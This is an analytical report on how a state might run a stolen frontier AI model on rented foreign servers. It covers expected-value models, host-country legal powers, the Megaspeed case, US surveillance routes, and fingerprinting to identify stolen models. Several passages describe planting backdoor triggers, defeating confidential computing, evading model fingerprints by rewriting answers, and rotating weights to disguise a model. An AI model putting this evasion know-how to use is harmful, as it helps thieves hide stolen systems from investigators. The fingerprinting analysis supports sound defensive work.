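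A stolen AI model has very low Persistence. Open-weight models are three to ten months behind, so it has almost no chance of still being ahead of them after a year, even if nobody discovers the theft. The formula therefore favors using the model at once, which for a state with few chips probably means renting them.

But a stolen model still works after the theft is exposed, unlike a software flaw, which is useless once the target fixes it. Much of what the thief stands to lose is separate from the model, such as its insider at the laboratory or its relations with the host government. Axelrod and Iliev note that the gain from using a resource should account for such indirect losses, but their formula has no separate term for them.

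It is easy to add one. Suppose that renting brings a chance q of exposure in each period, that exposure makes the model worthless, and that it also costs the thief an amount L in other ways. If s now stands for the extra value of running the model abroad in that period instead of at home, and home use carries no risk, renting pays when:

s > q × (L + wPV)

The term wPV is what the model would still be worth to the thief in later periods. It shrinks as open-weight models catch up, so a thief whose model is nearly out of date has little of that value left to lose. The other losses do not shrink in the same way, because an insider is just as valuable and a scandal just as embarrassing. The extra value of renting also falls, since a model barely better than a free one is hardly worth running in bulk. When the stolen model's lead is short, a brief, intensive rental early on is therefore easier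 to justify than a long one.

### An invented example

These numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. Two states have stolen the same model and are deciding where to run it for a year. One has many chips at home and would get 100 points of value from running the model there, or 110 if it rented chips abroad. The other has few chips and would get 5 points at home or 60 abroad. If exposed, either state would lose 80 points in total, including any value lost from the model.

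Each month abroad brings a 3 percent risk of exposure. The chance of going undetected for a year is 0.97 to the twelfth power, or about 69.4 percent, which leaves a 30.6 percent chance of exposure. Exposure would mean a loss of 80 points, so the expected loss is 24.5 points.

| | Many chips at home | Few chips at home |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value at home | 100 | 5 |
| Value abroad | 110 | 60 |
| Extra value of renting | 10 | 55 |
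| Expected loss from exposure | 24.5 | 24.5 |
| Better choice | Stay at home | Rent abroad |
| Break-even monthly risk | 1.1% | 9.2% |

The state with few chips rents foreign servers even though it gains only 55 points from renting and would lose 80 if exposed. It would run the model at home only if the monthly risk of exposure rose above about 9.2 percent. The state with many chips would do so at a monthly risk of just over 1.1 percent.

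The state with many chips might still rent for a short time. If it could collect all 10 extra points in the first three months, while the model was furthest ahead, its risk of exposure would be about 9 percent and its expected loss about 7 points, less than it would gain. This estimate assumes that the risk ends with the rental, but the provider may keep payment and traffic records for years, and an investigator could find them later.

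Nobody knows the real monthly risk of discovery. A rough comparison is with attacks that use previously unknown software flaws, which lasted 312 days on average, according to a figure that Axelrod and Iliev cite. If discovery was equally likely in every month, that implies a monthly risk of between 9 and 10 percent. At that level, even the state with few chips would be close to indifferent. A single rented server might be harder to find than an attack that touches many victims' machines, but the company that rents it out might notice the operation.

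### Misjudging the risk

There are no public cases to estimate the risk from, so a thief state has to guess, and its guess could easily be wrong by a factor of three or four. In the example, renting would be worthwhile for the state with many chips if the true monthly risk were 1 percent instead of 3, and it would be a mistake for the state with few chips if the risk were 10 percent.

Even skilled attackers have failed to foresee exposure. The computer worm Stuxnet damaged about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Its designers took great care to hide it, and it went undetected for 17 months, but the code escaped from the plant. Axelrod and Iliev suggest that the attackers may not have given enough weight to the consequences, including the harm of setting a precedent for industrial sabotage by cyberattack. The attackers might have gone ahead anyway, given how much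 they wanted to slow Iran's nuclear program. A thief with a similarly urgent purpose might also give too little thought to what happens if its server is found.

The people who choose the server may also not be the ones who suffer if someone finds it. A hacking unit gets the credit for what it achieves with the model, while the foreign ministry has to deal with the scandal. The state might be better off running the model on domestic servers, but the unit would still rent foreign ones if nobody above it was paying attention.

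Mistakes can also make a thief too cautious. Lohn writes that the Chinese government is acutely aware that developers can build their own worldviews, or even hidden triggers, into AI systems. American research has found that a trigger can be planted in a model with as few as 250 training documents. A thief cannot easily prove that its stolen model has no triggers, so it might hold back from using the model even if the developer never planted any. But this fear would also apply to running the model at home, where a hidden trigger could do harm even if no outsider found the model. It is therefore more a reason not to use the model at all than a reason not to rent foreign servers.

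### Denial

A state that stole a model could also deny everything. Axelrod and Iliev note that governments deny espionage so routinely that their denials are a "polite fiction". China has rejected accusations of hacking for years while its operations continued, and in 2025 a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Claude in a campaign against roughly thirty organizations, as Woodward and Rogoyski report. In *Dark models*, Lee (2026) argues that AI is making Chinese cyberattacks harder to detect and punish.

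Denial would be harder if investigators found the weights on a rented server. The thief state could hardly dispute that someone had stolen the model, but it could still blame criminals or the front company, which might limit the diplomatic damage. Denial would not stop the laboratory from fixing the weakness that allowed the theft, save an insider from arrest or restore the thief's exclusive access. If denial halved the loss in the invented example, from 80 points to 40, the expected loss over a year would be about 12 points, and the state with many chips would still run the model at home.

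## What a host government can compel and inspect

The host government is better placed than foreign spies to look for a stolen model, because its officers can lawfully demand the hosting provider's records and enter the data center. But they usually need to suspect a crime first, and a front company that pays its bills on time gives them little reason to.

### Legal powers in Malaysia and Singapore

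Chinese companies use data centers in Malaysia, and some of the firms that rent out the chips in those data centers are based in Singapore. In both countries, police investigating a crime can obtain a provider's documents, search its premises and examine its computers.

| Power | Malaysia | Singapore |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Demand records | Criminal Procedure Code, s. 51 | Criminal Procedure Code 2010, s. 20 |
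| Search premises | Criminal Procedure Code, s. 54 | Criminal Procedure Code 2010, s. 24 |
| Examine a computer | Criminal Procedure Code, s. 116B | Criminal Procedure Code 2010, s. 39 |
| Demand decryption keys | Criminal Procedure Code, s. 116B | Criminal Procedure Code 2010, s. 40 |
| Intercept communications | Criminal Procedure Code, s. 116C | Ministerial directions under the Telecommunications Act 1999 |

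Police in Malaysia need permission from the Public Prosecutor, not a judge, to intercept messages. In urgent cases under the Security Offences (Special Measures) Act 2012, a senior police officer can intercept them without that permission. During a search, an officer of at least inspector rank is entitled to the data on a computer and to any passwords or codes needed to read it.

Singapore's police can examine any computer they reasonably suspect is connected with an arrestable offense, meaning one that allows arrest without a warrant. They need the Public Prosecutor's authorization to demand a decryption key, and anyone who refuses to provide one can face up to three years in prison. That threat works only on people Singapore can arrest. A thief's engineers could keep the keys in their own country, so that the hosting provider has none to hand over.

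Police also need an offense to investigate, and merely running a stolen model may not be one in either country. Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, as its Ministry of Home Affairs explains in *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). But between February 2025 and July 2026, it charged four people and four companies with offenses that included fraud by false representation to server suppliers, which carries up to 20 years in prison. A front company that lied to a Singaporean provider about who would use its chips might face a similar charge, whatever it ran on them.

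Malaysia's rules on AI chips mostly concern chips that leave the country. According to the journalist Tan Ai Leng (2026), in *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*, importing AI chips requires no permit. Since July 2025, the Strategic Trade Act 2010 has required a permit to send high-performance American chips out of Malaysia or through it. Giving customs false information about them is an offense under the Customs Act 1967. A state that runs a stolen model on rented chips in Malaysia would break neither law if it left the chips where they are. The trade ministry visits data centers as part of its regular monitoring, but confirming that the chips are still there doesn't show what they are running.

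Police in either country would have a clearer case if the thief used the model for hacking, since both countries have computer crime laws that cover attacks launched from their territory. Both can also gather evidence for foreign prosecutors under their mutual legal assistance laws, so an investigation could begin with a request from the United States.

In the United Arab Emirates, formal powers matter less because the state is so close to the companies that run the data centers. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser, is also the chairman of G42, the country's leading AI company. An Emirati official might simply ask G42 about a customer. Prosecutors can also authorize searches and interception, and federal criminal law applies even in the financial free zones of Dubai and Abu Dhabi, which have their own commercial laws. A front company there probably could not rely on its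 provider to resist the government.

### What someone in the building can read

An operator has the technical ability to read some customers' data without a legal order. Many customers rent virtual machines, which are software partitions of a shared server. The operator's software runs underneath each virtual machine and can copy its memory and disks without interrupting it. K3's weights are about 1.56 terabytes and would take around 21 minutes to copy over a ten-gigabit connection. With the operator's help, a host government could get the weights, prompts and outputs without sending anyone to the building.

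A customer that rents whole machines can encrypt their disks and keep the operator's software off them. But the operator usually still controls each server's management controller, a small separate computer that can restart the machine and change its low-level software. Disk encryption also protects a running server less well than one that is switched off, because the encryption key and the model's weights are both in memory while the server runs.

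Some tenants install their own servers and chips in rented data center space, as Megaspeed's Malaysian affiliate, Speedmatrix, does. The landlord has no account on the machines but still controls the doors, power and network cables. A thief could do the same, but it would have to buy the chips and would lose most of the speed and flexibility that made renting them attractive.

### Confidential computing

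A thief could try to shut the server's operator out with confidential computing. The server's main processor isolates the customer's software and encrypts its memory with a key that never leaves the processor. Since the H100, NVIDIA's AI chips have been able to join this protected area, and the data passing between them and the processor is encrypted. Before sending the weights, the thief's computer requests a signed report on the server's hardware and software, a step called attestation. It checks the signature against the chip makers' certificates and sends the key that unlocks the weights only if the report is in order. The operator should then see only encrypted data.

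Confidential computing would defeat a curious technician, but it is much weaker against someone who can open the server, as several research teams showed in 2025 and 2026. A team led from KU Leuven in Belgium built a device for about $50 that broke the memory protection of both Intel and AMD server processors, in an attack called Battering RAM that worked on an older type of memory. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix extended such attacks to the current type with TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000. They extracted the secret keys that processors use to sign attestation reports. With those keys, they could pass off an unprotected machine as a protected one, including to a customer relying on NVIDIA's confidential computing.

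Intel and AMD responded that these products are not designed to stop physical attacks. This is reasonable for a bank that trusts its cloud provider's guards, but a state running a stolen model is hiding from the people who control physical access to the servers.

An operator may not have to open the machine to compromise protected software. In January 2026, researchers at CISPA, a German security institute, disclosed StackWarp, a flaw in AMD processors that let whoever controls a server's underlying software tamper with the protected software running on top of it. AMD has issued fixes, but they only work if the operator installs them.

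Nobody has publicly used these attacks to copy a frontier model. The memory that holds the weights is inside the AI chip's package, where it is harder to reach than the main processor's memory. The attacks also generally require someone to tamper with the server before the customer's software starts. If police arrive with a warrant and switch off a running machine, they may destroy the keys they wanted. Confidential computing helps the thief most before anyone is suspicious, because a host government that already suspects the customer can have the operator prepare a compromised server and wait for the thief to load the model.

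Attestation depends on keys and certificates from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA, which are all American companies. Anyone who has stolen a model from an American company would also have to trust that none of the three had helped the US government, willingly or under a court order.

Even with perfect encryption, the operator could still see the customer's name, payments, power use and network traffic. Microsoft researchers reported in November 2025 that the size and timing of encrypted packets can reveal the topic of a conversation with an AI model. A careful thief could disguise these patterns by padding its traffic or sending answers in batches, though this would slow responses somewhat.

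### The Megaspeed case

The most detailed public example of host governments investigating a computing company concerns smuggled chips, not stolen models. Alice Huang, also known as Huang Le, took control of Megaspeed in 2023. The Business Times' *Alleged Chinese spy at centre of Nvidia firestorm is in Beijing* (2026) reports that Megaspeed had been the Singapore subsidiary of 7Road, a Chinese video game company, which sold it to Huang Le Ltd, a British Virgin Islands company. Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reports that NVIDIA approved Megaspeed within four days of its creation. Megaspeed became NVIDIA's largest customer in Southeast Asia, and its assets grew from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024.

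The US Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 after noticing signs that someone might be diverting chips. In a joint statement with Commerce, the Department of Justice (2026) said investigators asked NVIDIA in May 2025 for its records of sales to Megaspeed. NVIDIA put the company on its "no sell" list the following month. By then Megaspeed had probably bought most of the chips it wanted. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) cites earlier reporting that Megaspeed spent more than $4.8 billion on NVIDIA chips over two years.

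Singapore had begun its own investigation in February 2025. Police and customs suspected several companies of making false declarations about servers that went through Singapore to Malaysia and possibly beyond. On June 24, 2025, American export control agents inspected Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang. Singapore's police interviewed her the same day and impounded her passport under section 112 of the Criminal Procedure Code because she did not live in Singapore.

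The two governments describe that day differently. The Department of Justice calls the inspection an "enforcement action" conducted with Singaporean law enforcement. The Ministry of Home Affairs calls it a "voluntary" check and adds that this was how Singapore first learned of American interest in Megaspeed. If so, the United States had been investigating a company in a friendly country for at least six months without telling its government.

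Singapore's police wanted information from Supermicro, the US company that supplied the servers, and in July 2025 they asked the US authorities to secure its cooperation. They repeated the request several times from September, but by November 2026 they had received only limited information. In February 2026 the police concluded that they had insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed an offense over the declarations. They warned her for knowingly giving them inaccurate information that played down her role in Megaspeed, returned her passport after eight months and barred her from coming back. Their investigation of the company and six other people continues, but none of the six has been in Singapore since it began.

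Malaysian police opened an inquiry in April 2025 into American allegations that smugglers were moving advanced chips through the country, according to AsiaOne's *A secret transit hub for Nvidia AI chips?* (2026). When reporters asked the home minister in November 2026 whether police had found any evidence, he declined to say, according to Malaysiakini's *Cops probing alleged Nvidia chip diversion since April 2025, says Saifuddin* (2026). The trade ministry denied that it had ever cleared Megaspeed or Speedmatrix, whose data centers its officials had visited. Less than a week later, the ministry was still working with customs to find out whether chips had left the country legally, The Star's *Miti, Customs probing whether semiconductor chips were legally re-exported via Malaysia* (2026) reports.

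The case became a scandal in November 2026, when media reported that Alice Huang had had a relationship with Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, and might have been spying on him for China. *US agents, Singapore officials conducted Megaspeed check in June 2025* (Business Times, 2026) reports that some US authorities suspect she had ties to Chinese espionage. Beijing denies that she was a spy. Singapore's government says it never investigated her for espionage, and neither it nor the United States has confirmed that a foreign intelligence service targeted Jensen Huang. NVIDIA's board opened an investigation, and he resigned on November 12. Chief financial officer Colette Kress took over in the interim.

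Megaspeed says it takes export controls seriously and cooperated with American inspections. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that the company has hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its chips.

On November 23, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List, its trade blacklist. Selling them anything covered by US export rules now requires a license, which the department will normally refuse. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the department cited a risk of diversion but did not state that any took place. Days later, Bloomberg reported that two Chinese firms had installed NVIDIA's Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center linked to Alice Huang.

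### How quickly hosts act

Megaspeed took its current name in March 2023. The joint American and Singaporean visit came 27 months after the name change, and the blacklisting came 44 months after it. At that pace, a thief could have rented chips, used a stolen model for the three to ten months before open-weight models caught up, and closed the account long before the visit.

Megaspeed was also far easier to notice than a thief with 64 chips would be. It bought billions of dollars' worth of hardware from one supplier, which kept records that investigators could request. But the investigators were trying to trace the chips across several countries, which is slow. A tip that a stolen model was running on a particular server would give police much less to investigate, and they might act within days.

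Megaspeed's filings gave little indication of who was in charge. According to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026), they list only two officers, both Singapore citizens, and media reports said Alice Huang left as managing director in late 2023. Yet the US agents who interviewed her in June 2025 regarded her as the chief executive, and Singapore says she was also chair and a key controller. A thief's front company could similarly list local officers while someone else runs it.

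A small tenant could also get caught up in an investigation of its provider. Agents who came to count Megaspeed's chips might have asked for its customer list, and a front company on that list would have faced questions. A thief from China might prefer a provider with Chinese owners, because they would be less likely to report the thief, but American investigators now watch these providers most closely.

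### Why a host might help or look away

The November 2026 rule on remote access gives governments a new reason to help the United States. In it, the Bureau of Industry and Security warns that it will monitor "for countries that tolerate evasion" and consider import restrictions, new license requirements for chips or a lower status in the US export control system. It could also blacklist the companies involved. The rule treats Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries as having a higher-than-normal risk of diversion, so their governments already need to show that they don't tolerate it.

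The threat concerns evasion of the rule, and a small installation running a stolen model could stay below the rule's threshold. But a government that found a stolen model and did nothing would have trouble convincing Washington that it took smaller matters seriously.

Malaysia has 117 data centers, of which only about 55 are operating, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Govt urges Nvidia to be transparent about Megaspeed* (2026). Many of them will need American chips, so the country has a lot to lose. A week after the blacklisting, the trade minister told local operators to avoid the seven companies. He also urged NVIDIA to be more open about its buyers, which suggests that Malaysia did not want to take all the blame.

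The same investment gives Malaysia a reason not to investigate too closely. Chinese companies have reserved much of the region's computing power for years ahead, and China is Malaysia's largest trading partner. Malaysia could lose some of that business if it exposed a Chinese intelligence operation, and announcing that spies had used one of its data centers would probably deter new tenants. A host in this position might prefer to have the provider close the account quietly. The thief would then lose its server but avoid a scandal, unless the host also privately told the Americans.

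Some host governments have made commitments to the United States. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) describes Pax Silica, an initiative that the US State Department launched in December 2025. The 24 signatories of its declaration, including Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, commit to protecting sensitive technologies from "undue access, influence, or control". The wording is broad enough to cover a stolen model but doesn't require signatories to search for one.

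A host might also cooperate to avoid being hacked. International lawyers disagree about whether a foreign state that breaks into a server violates the host country's sovereignty. France and the African Union consider any unauthorized access a violation. Most Western states require physical damage, loss of function or interference with government functions, according to Kurosaki, while Britain does not accept that such a rule exists yet and the United States avoids taking a position. American spies could therefore copy data from a server in Malaysia without breaking any rule that the United States accepts. It would be up to Malaysia to complain, and the state that stole the model could not easily encourage it to do so without admitting whose server it was. If Malaysia wants to keep foreign spies out of its data centers, it has a reason to offer to search the data centers itself.

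### Diplomatic immunity for servers

A thief state might try to use diplomatic law to shield its servers from the host government. Under the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, a host's officers may not enter an embassy without permission, and an embassy's archives are inviolable wherever they are. A state could argue that its files on a rented server count as archives, but it would have to admit that the server was its own, because a front company cannot claim immunity.

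The state could instead run the model inside its embassy. An eight-chip server draws about 14 kilowatts, which many office buildings can supply, and the host may not legally open the diplomatic bag that brings in the drives. The 64 chips Moonshot recommends would need about eight times as much power and substantial cooling, and a host that monitored the embassy's electricity use might become suspicious. The state would also have to obtain the servers itself, and if it can do that, it can usually run them more safely at home.

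Estonia has negotiated protection for servers outside an embassy. Under a 2017 agreement with Luxembourg, it keeps backups of important state databases in a data center there, often called a data embassy. The backups are meant to let the government keep working if an attack or invasion disables its systems at home. Luxembourg's officials may not enter the premises without Estonia's consent, and the data and equipment are immune from search and seizure. The two countries needed a special treaty because the Vienna Convention was not written with data centers in mind.

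Saudi Arabia has proposed something similar for AI. Its draft Global AI Hub Law, published for consultation in April 2025, would let a foreign government operate a data center in the kingdom under that government's laws, with privileges and immunities set out in a bilateral agreement. Other types of hub would let private operators and their customers apply a foreign country's law to their data, if Saudi Arabia approved that country.

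Such a hub would suit a thief better than Estonia's arrangement, because a large cluster of AI chips would look normal there. Everyone would know which state was using the building but not what it was running. But the immunity would bind only Saudi Arabia, so American spies could still try to get in. A Chinese government hub also couldn't easily get American chips, so it would probably have to bring scarce Huawei chips from home.

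### Allied, neutral and friendly hosts

Japan is probably among the worst places for a Chinese agency to run a stolen American model. It is a treaty ally of the United States and a Pax Silica signatory, and its new cyber defense law allows the government to enter and disable servers used in attacks. But Japan can act only if it knows the model is there. Tencent's 15,000 rented chips show that large Chinese customers are not unusual in Japan, and the United States might withhold a tip to protect its source, much as it apparently did not tell Singapore about Megaspeed. Discovery would therefore do the thief much more harm in an allied country, though it is not necessarily much more likely there.

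Malaysia trades heavily with both sides, and its response is harder to predict. It would have to consider what each side might do in return. It might ask for evidence that Washington didn't want to share, or take months over a formal request. If the thief is renting servers for only a few months, that delay might be enough protection. The November rule makes a long delay worse for Malaysia than it was when Megaspeed was growing, so the next investigation may be faster than the last.

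A host friendly to the thief would be the least likely to help American investigators, and might warn the thief about their requests. Few such countries have thousands of advanced chips to spare, and those that want more American chips have to keep the US government satisfied. Even a friendly host's spies could read the thief's prompts or copy the weights.

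## How the victim state could find and identify its model

Before the United States could accuse another state of running a stolen American model on rented servers, it would have to get access to the servers or their data, recognize the model, and work out which state was using it. It could succeed at one of these and fail at the others. American spies might read a front company's traffic for months without realizing that the model behind it was stolen. A developer might recognize its own model from a hacking agent's behavior but not know where the server is.

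### Warrants for data held by American companies

US investigators can get access most easily when the thief rents servers from an American company. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, a US court can order a cloud provider to hand over a customer's data if investigators show probable cause to believe that it contains evidence of a crime. The Congressional Research Service's *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act* explains that a provider must produce data in its possession, custody or control, wherever the data is. The act settled a dispute that had reached the Supreme Court, in which Microsoft fought a warrant for emails it stored in Ireland.

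The act does not bring every foreign provider under American law. The Justice Department says the act did not change the limits of US jurisdiction over companies. In *Application of the CLOUD Act to EU Entities*, a legal memo for the Dutch government, Ramos, Maciejewski and Jongen (2022) explain those limits. A foreign provider with an American parent company is within reach, because the parent counts as controlling its subsidiary's data. An office in the United States can also be enough. Otherwise, a court would consider factors such as whether the provider sells or advertises to Americans or uses American servers.

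Those contacts must also relate to the case. A Malaysian provider that rents chips to a few American customers might therefore be able to resist a warrant about a different customer. That would be the case if the customer's front company were in Singapore and its data had never left Malaysia. Ramos and colleagues also advise companies that want to avoid the act altogether not to employ US nationals who have access to the data.

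Lawyers disagree about how much encryption helps. The Dutch memo argues that the act does not require providers to be able to decrypt data, so prosecutors may struggle to show that a provider without the keys controls the data they want. heise online's *US Authorities Have Far-Reaching Access to European Cloud Data* summarizes a University of Cologne opinion warning that providers could face heavy fines or criminal penalties if they lock themselves out of data they may later have to produce. Either way, a warrant can also cover the provider's own account records.

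Like the host government's search powers, a warrant is mainly useful for following up a tip about a particular customer.

### Section 702 and the 2024 change

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American intelligence agencies collect the communications of non-Americans outside the United States from American providers, without probable cause or a court order for each person. A special court approves the general procedures for up to a year at a time, and the agencies choose the targets. They had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Mondaq's *Congress Again Approaches Deadline for Extending FISA 702 Authorities* lists foreign governments among the approved subjects, so a state's engineers would be natural targets if they logged in to an American company's servers.

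In *Expert Opinion on the Current State of U.S. Surveillance Law and Authorities*, Vladeck (2021) says it can be argued that Section 702 covers data that American companies and their subsidiaries store abroad. A court can hold a provider in contempt for ignoring a Section 702 order. Data that only foreigners hold, outside the United States, may instead fall under Executive Order 12333, which covers intelligence work and which Vladeck calls less regulated and far more secretive.

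Congress extended the law to more companies in 2024. The surveillance court had ruled that one company did not count as a communications provider. According to the Brennan Center, an advocacy group, the New York Times identified the company as a data center for cloud computing. The law firm ZwillGen believes that the ruling excluded companies that only had access to equipment. Congress then added service providers with access to equipment that transmits or stores communications. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) lists a few exceptions, such as homes and restaurants, but data centers are not among them.

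This could matter to a thief that installs its own servers in a rented hall, because the landlord has access to the equipment. The Brennan Center warns that many such companies cannot pick out one customer's messages and would have to give the NSA the equipment or copy everything on it. The Center is concerned about Americans' privacy, but a copy of everything could include a stolen model. It is less clear whether the law lets the NSA keep the weights, because, as Vladeck notes, the text refers only to the contents of communications, which would cover prompts and answers more easily than a file on a disk.

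The government has promised to use the wider definition sparingly. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act Explanatory Statement* (Congressional Record, 2024) limits it to the type of provider in the court case and calls the number of such companies "extremely small". The list is classified, so a thief cannot check whether its provider is on it.

Section 702 expired on June 12, 2026, but collection has continued because orders already in force last until their own expiry dates (Congressional Research Service, *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal*, 2026). That gives the agencies until March 17, 2027 (Sledge, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, 2026). Some lawmakers worry that providers will go to court to stop cooperating before then, but McDaniel's *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*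 (2026) reports that people on all sides of the debate expect such challenges to fail.

As of November 18, Congress had not decided whether to renew the law through the annual defense bill. The main dispute is over whether agencies should need a warrant to search the collected data for Americans' communications, a requirement that would not help a foreign thief. Failure to renew the law would help the thief, because after March the agencies would generally need a separate order for each target, with probable cause to believe that the target was a foreign power or its agent. Probable cause would be easy to show for a known intelligence unit but much harder for a front company only suspected of links to a state.

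### Providers with no American ties

A careful thief would avoid American providers. It might rent from a local company with no American owner, office or customers, which neither a CLOUD Act warrant nor a Section 702 order can reach. But American intelligence agencies also collect information without providers' cooperation.

Intelligence agencies can break into foreign companies' servers. Documents that the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked more than a decade ago showed that the NSA had hacked servers at the headquarters of Huawei, the Chinese technology company, and that Britain's GCHQ had hacked Belgacom, the largest telecom company in Belgium, a close ally of Britain. A mid-sized cloud provider in Southeast Asia would probably be an easier target than Huawei was, though these operations don't prove that either agency is now looking for stolen models.

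Allied agencies can also provide access. In 2014 the Dutch intelligence service AIVD got into the network of Cozy Bear, a Russian hacking group that worked from a university building in Moscow. According to 2018 reports in the Dutch media, the AIVD also took over a security camera in the corridor and compared the faces of people who came and went with those of known Russian spies. It warned the Americans when the group attacked the State Department. A thief that has studied only American surveillance law would miss this risk.

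The United States could also recruit an insider. A rental may involve half a dozen companies, and a network engineer at any of them could copy customer records without leaving signs of a break-in. The insider could even be one of the thief's own staff, since an engineer who sets up the server knows what it is running. The thief would face that risk at home too, but its police have more control over engineers who stay in the country.

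| Route | What the United States needs | Reaches a provider with no US ties? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CLOUD Act warrant | Probable cause and jurisdiction over the provider | No |
| Section 702 order | A foreign target and a provider under US law | No |
| Hacking | A weakness in the provider's or customer's systems | Yes |
| Allied service | An ally with access that is willing to share | Yes |
| Human source | A person with access who can be persuaded | Yes |

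Avoiding American providers therefore protects the thief more from legal action than from espionage. It also removes the simplest way to turn suspicion into evidence a court would accept.

### Backdoors and location tracking in chips

Almost any provider the thief chose would use American chips. If those chips could secretly report what they were doing, the provider's nationality would hardly matter. On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoor risks in its H20, a weakened AI chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in chips and said American AI experts had revealed that NVIDIA had mature technology for locating its chips and shutting them down remotely.

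The regulator published no technical evidence. NVIDIA denied that its chips had backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely, and its chief security officer argued that a built-in kill switch would help hackers. Outsiders can't easily confirm the denial, because a modern AI chip has tens of billions of transistors. Still, nobody has publicly demonstrated such a backdoor, and the accusation suited a government that was already pushing its companies to use domestic chips.

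American agencies have interfered with hardware on its way to customers. An NSA document from 2010 includes photographs of staff opening packages of Cisco network equipment to install surveillance implants. In August 2025, Reuters reported that US officials had hidden tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers that they thought might be diverted to China. In both cases, officials had to select particular shipments first. The trackers could show where a server went but not what anyone later ran on it.

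Software can also check a chip's location. In December 2025 NVIDIA announced an optional monitoring service for data center operators, and Reuters reported that it could estimate a chip's location from how long messages take to travel between the chip and NVIDIA's servers. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a message takes no more than four milliseconds to go from a server in Singapore to a chip and back, the chip must be less than about 400 kilometers away, so it could be in Kuala Lumpur but not in China. A slow reply proves much less, since the chip could be far away or the network could be congested.

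The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location verification on export-controlled AI chips. In April 2026, Lohn expected more such bills and told the US commission that some sacrifices were likely to be worthwhile, although location verification has downsides and people may find ways around it.

Location verification would do little to expose a thief that rents chips, because the chips are where the records place them. It might even encourage renting, since chips smuggled home would report the wrong country or stop reporting, while a rented chip in Malaysia would pass every check. But a state that believed the Chinese regulator's stronger allegation would distrust American chips at home as much as abroad, and would want to run the model on Huawei chips.

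### Recognizing a model by its answers

Once investigators can send prompts to a suspicious server, asking the model what it is would be a poor way to identify it. Models trained on text that other models wrote sometimes give the wrong name. For example, DeepSeek's V3, a Chinese open-weight model, called itself ChatGPT soon after its release in December 2024. A thief can also train the stolen model to give a false name.

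The way a model responds is harder to disguise than its name. LLMmap, a tool that Pasquini and colleagues presented in 2025, sends a model carefully chosen prompts and compares the replies with those of known models. With eight prompts, it correctly identified which of 42 versions it was testing more than 95 percent of the time. That is good enough for a lead but less useful for proving theft, because a company that trained its own model on Claude's answers, as US agencies accuse Moonshot of doing, would also have a model that sounds like Claude.

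A secret trigger phrase gives better evidence. Before releasing a model, the developer trains it to give a specific strange answer to a prompt that no ordinary user would type. A company that distilled the model would probably never send that prompt, so it would not copy the answer. A thief who takes the weights also gets the trigger, without knowing it is there.

*DNF* (2026) tested triggers of this kind in three open models, all much smaller than a frontier model. The researchers planted the triggers, checked that they worked and then trained the models further on public collections of instructions and conversations, as a thief might to adapt a model to its own work. The table gives the share of attempts in which a Shakespeare-based version of the trigger produced the secret answer.

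| Stage | Mistral | Llama 3 | Falcon 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before further training | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| After training on Dolly | 76% | 64% | 62% |
| After training on UltraChat | 89% | 91% | 86% |

Unrelated models never gave the secret answer. Three of 10,000 ordinary prompts (0.03 percent) triggered the fingerprint by accident. *DNF* cites earlier work reporting rates of 3 percent for one older method and up to 10 percent for another.

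Even the worst result in the table would be good enough if a developer planted several triggers. If it planted ten, and each worked 62 percent of the time and failed independently, at least three would work in more than 99 percent of tests. If an unrelated model gave each secret answer 0.03 percent of the time, the chance of three or more matches would be about three in a billion. In practice the triggers would not be fully independent, because training that erased one would probably weaken the others. Several matches would still be strong evidence that the model was the developer's, and a single failed trigger would do little to weaken that evidence.

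*KinGuard* (2026) trains the model on a group of related texts, later gives it the beginning of one and compares what it writes next with the original. A long matching passage is harder to dismiss as a coincidence than a short secret answer. In one test on Llama 2, this still worked 98 percent of the time after further training on ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations.

These tests mostly imitate a thief who adapts the model without trying to remove the fingerprint, but an intelligence agency would try to remove it. Nasery and colleagues showed in 2025 that someone who controls the server can get around ten recently proposed fingerprinting methods while keeping the model useful. For example, the server can block or rewrite answers that look out of place. A developer can respond with methods that it keeps secret, so published results may understate what the leading companies can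 do, and the thief has no good way to find out what they can do. Lohn notes that a leak of Anthropic's code in 2026 revealed a routine meant to poison models built to copy its product, which suggests that at least one developer uses hidden countermeasures against imitators.

### Recognizing the weights themselves

An agency that can copy some of the weights can identify the model without querying it. If the thief hasn't changed the weights, a few megabytes are enough, because they contain millions of numbers that are very unlikely to match by chance. The agency wouldn't have to smuggle out the full weights, which take up more than a terabyte. It would need the developer's help to make the comparison, or at least a list of fingerprints for each version, which the developer could share without handing over the models.

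A thief could disguise a stolen model's weights without changing its behavior. Much of a language model's computation is multiplying lists of numbers by tables of weights, called matrices. If the thief rotates the lists in one part of the model and adjusts the next matrix to undo the rotation, the answers stay the same but almost every stored weight changes. The victim state would then find no match if it compared the files number by number.

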